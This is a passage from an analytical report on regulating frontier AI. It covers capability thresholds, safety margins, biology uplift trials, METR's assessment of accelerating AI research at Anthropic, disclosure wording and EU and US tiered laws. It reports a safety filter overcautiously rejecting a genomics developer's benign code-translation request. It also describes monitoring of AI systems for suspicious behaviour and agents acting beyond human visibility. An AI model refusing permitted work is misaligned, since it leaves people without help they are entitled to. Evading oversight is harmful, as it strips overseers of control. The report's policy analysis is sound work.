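| 104 days | 6.2 | 9.3 | 4.3 hours |
| Two months | 22.6 | 34 | 1.2 hours |

The last row accounts for a possible change in pace. METR's public evidence that the pace has doubled at Anthropic is an index of general ability, as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), and nobody knows whether time horizons have sped up as much. If they have, a margin based on the older trend is almost five times too narrow.

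A regulator can shrink the margin by reducing the delays. Monthly tests would cut it from 7.1 to 5.0. Building the safeguards in advance would cut it to 2.5, because the only remaining delay would be the three months between tests. Neither change would reduce the uncertainty in the measurement. Allowing for a 2.3-fold error in the horizon raises the original margin to about 16 and lowers the trigger to 2.4 hours, almost exactly GPT-5's horizon in August 2025.

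METR, for example, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. With a trigger at 5.6 hours and a danger level at 40, the model could be anywhere from just below the trigger to well past the danger level. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer and more open-ended ones, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

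A margin expressed as a multiple can also mislead because equal multiples are not always equally hard for AI to cross. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A sevenfold margin between 4 and 28 minutes would give almost no protection. The 40-hour example avoids this problem because its levels are above 30 minutes, where each doubling is about equally hard. A regulator using another scale would first have to check that this is true there too.

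### Biology: the test and the laboratory

Developers have tested more carefully for help with biological weapons than for any other specific danger. Anthropic sets two thresholds for such help. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher one concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of one of Anthropic's assessments, describes a model at this threshold as one that could help even well-funded expert teams create weapons worse than any in history, which would take the skill of a world-leading specialist. Evaluators therefore need to test for the lower threshold with novices and for the higher one with experts.

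The best models were already beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggested that they could help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this carried over to practical work, in a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

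Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Participants' use of the models also varied greatly, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what was wrong.

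This is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not turn novices into competent virologists in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on the core tasks 1.3 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. Given the success rate without AI, that range means about 5 to 15 people in 100 would succeed with it. Whoever wrote the threshold would have to decide whether 15 counts as "significant" help.

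A trial like this is also slow. Its results were published in February 2026, six months after the last session. An ability that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in that time. The participants had mostly used models that developers had since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because later tools may make the models easier for novices to use.

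Software shows a similar gap between test results and real-world performance. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by models' index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam converted index scores into horizons instead of measuring both on the same tasks. But METR also found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people grade the work as a whole. Newsroom America reported that, in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful.

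These findings suggest that a test score is a lower bound on what a model can do on similar tasks, but not on the harm people could do with it, since harm also takes materials, practice and patience. Regulators could miss dangerous models if they forget that a model may be able to do more than its score shows, and could ban harmless ones if they treat a high score as proof that people could do harm with the model.

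### When ability arrives in a step

Anthropic's higher biology threshold depends less on scores than on expert opinion. *CB Threat Models* lists the weaknesses that kept Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026, below that threshold. The model favoured complicated designs over practical ones, set poor priorities, and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either, although it already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a step change.

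Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose a project has ten stages, all of which must go right, and the model handles each stage equally well:

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily at every stage, but its score on a test of the whole project stays near zero until late and then rises steeply. Developers have often made gains like the one from 70% to 95% within a year. The rise is even steeper if the model lacks only one ability. A system that has all the relevant knowledge but can't tell which plan will work fails nearly every time, and a single improvement in its judgment could make that knowledge usable at once.

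The safety margin in the previous example assumed smooth growth, so a jump like this could carry a model from below the trigger to above the danger level between two tests. The best defence is to measure each stage separately as well as the whole. In the novice trial, for example, the two groups had almost the same completion rates, but the people with AI did fairly consistently better on the individual steps. A legislature could take the early stages into account by adding warning levels below the main threshold. In an article about Anthropic's biology thresholds, gentic.news argued that a single threshold at the end of the scale biases assessors toward finding that a model hasn't crossed it, and that intermediate levels would push them toward caution.

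### Forecasting the next model

Tests can only measure models that already exist. To predict a future model's ability, forecasters usually extend a trend in past scores or estimate the ability that a planned amount of compute will produce. Zhang and colleagues checked the second method by fitting curves to older open models and then seeing whether newer ones stayed within them. The newer models did so on four of six tests, with an error of less than two percentage points. On hard mathematics, later models kept scoring above the limit predicted from their compute, because post-training methods had improved.

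One of the most striking forecasting misses was also in mathematics. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he had predicted that models would reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In his review, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress by even more than AI experts did, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

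Ajeya Cotra, who followed the field professionally, had a similar experience with METR's time horizons. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She had deliberately set her estimate above the long-run trend. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

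Forecasters have underestimated how well models would do on benchmarks, but in at least one case they overestimated how well people using models would do in the laboratory. Before the novice trial, Hong and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters to predict the results. On average, they expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

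This record is a reason not to approve a planned model under a ban on the basis of a forecast. A forecast that the model will cross the line can justify extra tests during training, when a false alarm does little harm. A forecast that it will stay below the line deserves less trust, especially for mathematics and coding, where developers can train against automatic checks. Regulators could also ask each developer to file its predictions before training, then compare them with the results. If a company's models regularly exceed its forecasts by 50%, its safety margin should be 50% wider.

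### Who has to prove it

Near the line, even a careful test will often be inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. If the law drew its line at a 40-hour horizon and the evidence were METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the defendant would be acquitted. A licensing scheme can reverse the burden, so that the applicant must show that its AI system is below the line and the regulator refuses the license if the evidence is unclear.

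American law contains examples of both. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown in trials that the medicine is safe and effective. For chemicals already on the market, a 1976 law put most of the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency. After a decade of study, the agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later a court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024. Under the drug rules, though, patients wait years for medicines that turn out to work.

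Suppose a regulator tests 100 models and gets unclear results for 30, of which 3 are actually over the line.

| If the result is unclear | Harmless models held back | Prohibited models let through |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove danger | 0 | 3 |
| The developer must prove safety | 27 | 0 |

Holding all 30 back is worthwhile if letting one prohibited model through does more than nine times as much damage as needlessly delaying a harmless one. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control will think the damage is far greater than that. People who consider the danger speculative will think far fewer than 3 in 30 are prohibited, in which case holding them all back can do more harm than good. Better tests help in either case because they leave fewer unclear results.

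The drawbacks of caution are already visible on a small scale. Anthropic applied protective measures for novel weapons to Claude Mythos 5 even though it had concluded that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold, according to gentic.news. Its public counterpart, Fable 5, had filters that sent suspicious requests to an older model. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes how the filter immediately rejected a request from Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, for help translating one of his programs into another programming language. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% but kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Patro could still use an older model, but a researcher waiting for a model that a regulator had withheld altogether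 would have lost more.

Being too permissive is harder to correct than being too strict. Anthropic could loosen its filter within two months, but nobody can recall published weights. This is a reason to place the burden on developers, at least for abilities that could cause irreversible harm.

Incentives are also a reason to make the developer prove safety. A developer gains from weak elicitation when a regulator must prove danger, because every low score helps its case, but it gains from tests convincing enough to settle the question when it must prove safety itself. The developer also holds most of the evidence. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written with deep access to the company, was published with most of its most informative evidence redacted. An outside regulator with a duty to prove danger would often have less evidence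 than METR did.

A developer can reasonably object that testing can't prove a model lacks a capability, since a prompt nobody has thought of might reveal it. A law that demanded certainty would in effect ban every capable model, so the law would have to define sufficient proof. It could require a set amount of computing and expert time for elicitation, including further training, and a score below the trigger by the full safety margin. A developer that met this standard could go ahead. If the model were later found to be over the line, the developer would have to stop but would not face prison for having reported an honest result.

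The deadline for that proof matters too. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) points out that risks now emerge earlier, during development. If a company has to prove safety only before it sells a model, its staff and agents may have been using the model for months by then. The drug rules again offer a precedent, since a company must submit evidence and clear regulatory review before it gives a new compound to the first volunteer, long before it can sell the drug.

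## The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

One of the main things a company's staff and agents do with an unreleased model is research on the next one. Casar's "skinny bill" and Khanna's proposal both single out one precursor trait, the ability to speed up AI research. This ability brings all the dangers of AI closer, rather than just one, as the ability to help with weapons does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives the same reason, warning that AI research alone could make the other threats on its list "develop very quickly".

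Suppose a company expects its models to reach a prohibited level of hacking skill in one year and a prohibited level of biological skill in two. If the pace of progress doubles, those times shrink to six months and one year. But building safeguards and running inspectors' tests would still take as long as before. In the earlier example of a 40-hour danger level, doubling the pace increased the safety margin needed from about 7-fold to 34-fold.

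The effect is far larger if acceleration feeds on itself. At double speed, a year's worth of old progress takes six months. If the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, the whole endless series adds up to only twelve months:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this general kind implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion assumes that each gain makes the next one come faster. If new ideas become harder to find just as quickly as AI speeds up the search, the pace stays at double, and twelve months bring two years' worth of progress.

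### Anthropic's definition of a doubling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The baselines are the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

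Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic added a clearer definition in version 3.1 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar.

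The example also shows why it is lower. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain instead of their usual threefold one. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to go three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts the figure at about two to three times. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, and computing stays on its old path, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. With the labour exponent of 0.55 that Tadepalli assumed in his argument for limiting research compute, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take about 7.4 times the labour instead of 9.

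Public figures for the speed-up at Anthropic vary widely, partly because people are measuring different stages of this chain. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the code figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Earlier in the year, an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the gain for research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6 times. None of these numbers can be compared directly with the factor of two in the policy.

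### What the policy requires afterwards

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to complete "moonshot" projects to protect itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to test its models' tendencies systematically and to have an internal team that can find more ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic will report publicly on all this, and at least one outside expert will review its reports.

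The threshold also limits Anthropic's discretion. Any model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and if a risk report on such a model has significant redactions, Anthropic must commission a full external review. The reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must have no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic also lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer at this level should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful company that paused alone might leave careless ones in the lead. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor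 will soon have one. That condition will rarely hold while several companies are close together at the frontier. The threshold is therefore more a warning than a prohibition, and a law would be needed to stop companies from crossing it.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look so far at whether a developer has reached such a threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff were at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with their combined hours equal to those of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.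 Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval extends both below and above 2, an inspector could not tell from these numbers whether the company had crossed the threshold of a doubling.

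The choice of method adds uncertainty beyond the interval. Under other reasonable analyses, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most real research is less well specified, and an index of tasks with clear answers can't show whether progress on that research has sped up as much.

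To meet Anthropic's definition, the acceleration also has to come largely from automation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before:

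1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

The baseline period is also a problem, because the policy calls for a comparison with progress made with little help from AI, and AI was already helping Anthropic's engineers in 2025. If that help was significant, METR's baseline pace was too high, and the true acceleration is larger than 1.9.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public can examine the trend in scores but not the reasons for the 80%, which Cotra says are among the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic said it was withholding information "that could accelerate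 other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would bring on the danger that the threshold is meant to signal, but the redactions also protect the company's trade secrets. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least knew how much they were missing. An official bound to secrecy could read the evidence without spreading it.

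### The August risk report

Three months earlier, Anthropic's own August risk report had kept its estimate of the danger from automated research at "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company was less confident in that estimate than before because its models had largely mastered its best task-based tests. Anthropic therefore had to rely on signs from its research process.

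Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

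The public wording was accurate but misleading. A reader could have taken "less than two" to mean 1.3, a comfortable distance from the threshold, when the company's own estimate was too close to the threshold for any measurement to tell them apart. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

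### Two statements in two days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Its position changed over about two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original securities filing | The company might recognize an acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had noticed an acceleration late before |
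| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress is probably about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, based on its expectations |

Anthropic explained in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

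The system card and the amendment can both be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's index rose by 10 points a year before AI helped much and by 19 over the past year, and that the company forecasts a rise of 23 for the next. The company has not yet observed a doubling, so no current model meets the threshold on the trend so far, but the company itself has met it because it expects a doubling next year. Anthropic also addressed substitution in the Mythos 5.2 card, writing that the model does not seem close to replacing its research staff. In any case, a card can report where a model falls on a trend, but the rate of progress is a measure of the company rather than of any single model.

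Including expectations makes the threshold apply earlier. In the same invented example, a company that switched to double speed would be less than one point ahead of its old trend after a month and five points ahead after six months. If individual models often land three points above or below the trend, the change would be hard to distinguish from luck for the first few months. The research behind a model also happens before anyone can test it, so scores reflect how fast the company was working some time ago. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts of future models' results among the evidence it could not share.

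### A test of the model or of the company

A regulator could check for substitution by testing a model directly. The testers would need the model with its safeguards off, research problems it had not seen, human researchers working on the same problems with the same computing power, and the costs of using the model and the researchers. Another team could repeat the test, and if the model failed, the regulator would know which system to restrict.

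Checking for acceleration requires something closer to a financial audit. The auditors would need dated scores for every internal model, including abandoned ones, and records of staff numbers, computing and what AI agents did. They would also need a baseline fixed by law and forecasts filed in advance, so that the company could not revise them to suit the result. METR had much of this and spent eleven weeks on it, but its answer still depended on how it analysed the scores.

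The two methods also fail in different ways. A model test would miss a company that doubles its pace of research with thousands of mediocre agents directed by excellent scientists. A company audit might wrongly flag a small firm that is improving quickly because it copies its rivals, and it might pass a firm whose AI could replace every researcher but which has too few chips to run experiments. Ownership complicates matters further, because a developer could speed up its research with a rented model. A legal speed limit on self-improvement would have to rely on the audit, because speed depends on the whole operation, while a ban on possessing a system that can "automate" research would need the model test. The US bill's phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" seems to require both, but the bill ties the offence only to the system.

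### Faster research without automated researchers

A company's research can speed up a great deal while its models are still poor researchers. The evaluations that models designed for METR, none of which its staff judged useful, are evidence against substitution, because a company could hardly dismiss its scientists and rely on systems with such weak research judgment. They count for much less against acceleration. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineering takes up 60% of a research project and agents do that part ten times as fast, while people do the other 40% at their usual speed:

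speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 10) ≈ 2.2

The project goes more than twice as fast even though the agents contribute no ideas. For the reasons Cotra gives, that alone would not double a company's overall progress, but it shows how agents that are good at engineering but bad at choosing what to study could speed up a laboratory considerably.

### Measuring the pace directly

On 17 September, Anthropic published three measures of AI development that it was already tracking and wanted other leading developers to adopt. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) lists them as how much of the company's research AI does, how closely people oversee autonomous agents, and how the company divides its computing among different kinds of work. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had proposed slowing frontier AI development, a plan that depends on companies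 being able to compare their pace.

The share of research done by AI comes closest to the precursor trait in the US bill. Anthropic is watching for a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads, meaning that it makes consequential decisions such as which direction the research should take. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's data and found Claude leading internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A regulator would have to read such a chart carefully, because equal steps in the share don't have equal effects. If AI does its part of the work almost instantly, the remaining human part sets the pace:

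| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Raising the automated share of research work from 90% to 95% doubles the speed. The actual gains would be smaller because projects also wait for experiments to finish, but a legal trigger at 90% would still leave much less time than it appears to. The share also depends on how the company counts. If an agent writes a thousand lines of routine code and a scientist chooses the one experiment worth running, the company could credit each with half of the work, or either one with almost all of it.

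Oversight matters because agents now pass dozens of tasks to other agents, and the people nominally in charge may not see most of what happens. Oversight has little to do with speed. If two companies both doubled their pace, but staff at one understood each important decision while staff at the other approved whatever the agents suggested, the second company would be much more dangerous. Anthropic warned investors in its securities filing that it may lose visibility over some of its processes as it relies more on Claude.

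The allocation of computing is the easiest of the three to verify, as Anthropic points out. An inspector can compare the company's figures with its chips and electricity use, which isn't possible for a judgement about who led a project. The allocation shows how much effort the company puts into research but not what the research produces, and managers could describe an experiment on training methods as product testing. Together with regular test scores, though, it would help an auditor tell whether a company sped up because of AI or because it moved more chips into research.

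### The same acceleration at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds for this ability. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as revised in September 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles largely because of automation |
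| OpenAI | The model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

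METR's estimate of 1.9 would mean something different under each policy. It is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold. It would probably meet Google DeepMind's lower threshold, which doesn't specify how fast "substantially" is, although an earlier version gave a doubling as an example. It would be far below OpenAI's higher threshold, which amounts to a fivefold acceleration, but the assistance behind the estimate might well meet OpenAI's lower one. The companies also use different baselines, so they could all be progressing at the same speed and honestly report different results.

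The companies also differ in what they would do at their thresholds. OpenAI says it would halt further development at its higher level, which is further away than Anthropic's threshold, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic can continue. For officials to treat the companies alike, a law would have to set both a common baseline and a stated multiple.

### Dating a gradual crossing

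Nobody can say exactly when Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR thinks it may have happened by 15 July, and Cotra wrote on 6 November that it appeared to have happened. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, but still denied that its newest model met it. People who follow the field closely were surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

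Unreleased models made the change of pace much easier to see. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could believe there had been a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change. The system card for a Claude Haiku model had listed the acceleration as about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. A regulator who can test only what a company sells would therefore notice the acceleration later than the company's own staff, at a time when delay would do the most harm.

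The formal declaration appeared in a document for investors, where American law makes a company liable for serious misstatements and omissions. Anthropic faced no comparable penalty for writing "not yet by a factor of 2" in a voluntary report. The difference in liability may not explain why the wording changed, since the evidence was changing too, but it is a reason to require companies to state their best estimate and its range, and to sign both.

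Anthropic concedes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter duties. A threshold of 1.5 times the old pace would have been met by late September, when Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before it declared a doubling. The dispute over METR's confidence interval would not have affected this result, because the interval's lower end is 1.5. But METR's figure for all developers together is 1.4, which is below the threshold, so the legislature would still have to specify whose models to count.

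## Tiered duties in current laws and company policies

Anthropic says it may be sensible to add an earlier threshold with lighter duties, which would turn a single line into tiers. The European Union and three American states already have tiered laws, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published similar policies.

Every tier has a trigger, a duty and a time when the duty starts, such as the beginning of training or the day of release. The start time often matters as much as the duty, since a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. A tier may also allow exemptions, for instance if the developer can convince a regulator that its model is harmless.

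We can compare the schemes by applying them to a hypothetical developer, Larch, which had revenue of $600 million last year. It has just trained a model using 6 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell it in Europe and the United States. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Larch's model could be among the most capable in the world.

### Europe's two tiers

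The EU's AI Act puts every general-purpose model in a lower tier. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

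The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet the legal test, which is whether it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, likes this test because it doesn't depend on a fixed figure. A relative test wouldn't work for a ban, though, because last year's best model may stop meeting it when the leading models improve, even if it is as dangerous as before.

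Larch trained its model with six times the threshold amount of computation. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, which usually means before training ends. It can argue in the notification that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the tier. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. Larch would struggle to win an exception or a reassessment with a model close to the frontier.

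The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP of training compute is the act's main protection against small, capable models. The Commission can use this power on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories as of August 2025, and says that Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

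The Code's safety and security chapter divides this tier further. A signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the signatory must define levels, normally by what a model can do, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest level reached so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four risk headings.

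Much of the chapter accounts for gradual improvement. Signatories run lighter evaluations during development at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of computing or when a model gets new tools. They build in a safety margin and give the Commission a full report on the model before putting it on the market. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They also promise that if they find a risk unacceptable, they will not go ahead until they have reduced it.

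However, each signatory writes its own definition of "unacceptable". Larch could set its top level so high that no model would reach it for years. The safeguard would then depend on officials reading the document and objecting.

On 2 August 2026, those officials gained the power to act on their objections. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Larch, 3% would be $18 million. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and says it will continue and may intensify them. The AI Office may not have the staff to do much else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour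 Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in late July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for many of those uses. The amendments left the two tiers for general-purpose models unchanged. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, they also gave the AI Office sole oversight of systems that a company builds on its own model. This should help with capability creep, because the same officials can examine both a model and the tools that make it more capable.

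### Three American states

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company becomes a frontier developer when it has "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A frontier developer with revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year is a *large* frontier developer and has heavier duties. Larch exceeds the revenue threshold but has no model that meets the compute threshold, so it has no duties under SB 53.

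Suppose Larch then plans another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on the same model. California counts later training toward the total, which will be 1.1 × 10^26. Larch will take on both sets of duties as soon as it starts the run, without first spending time in the lighter tier.

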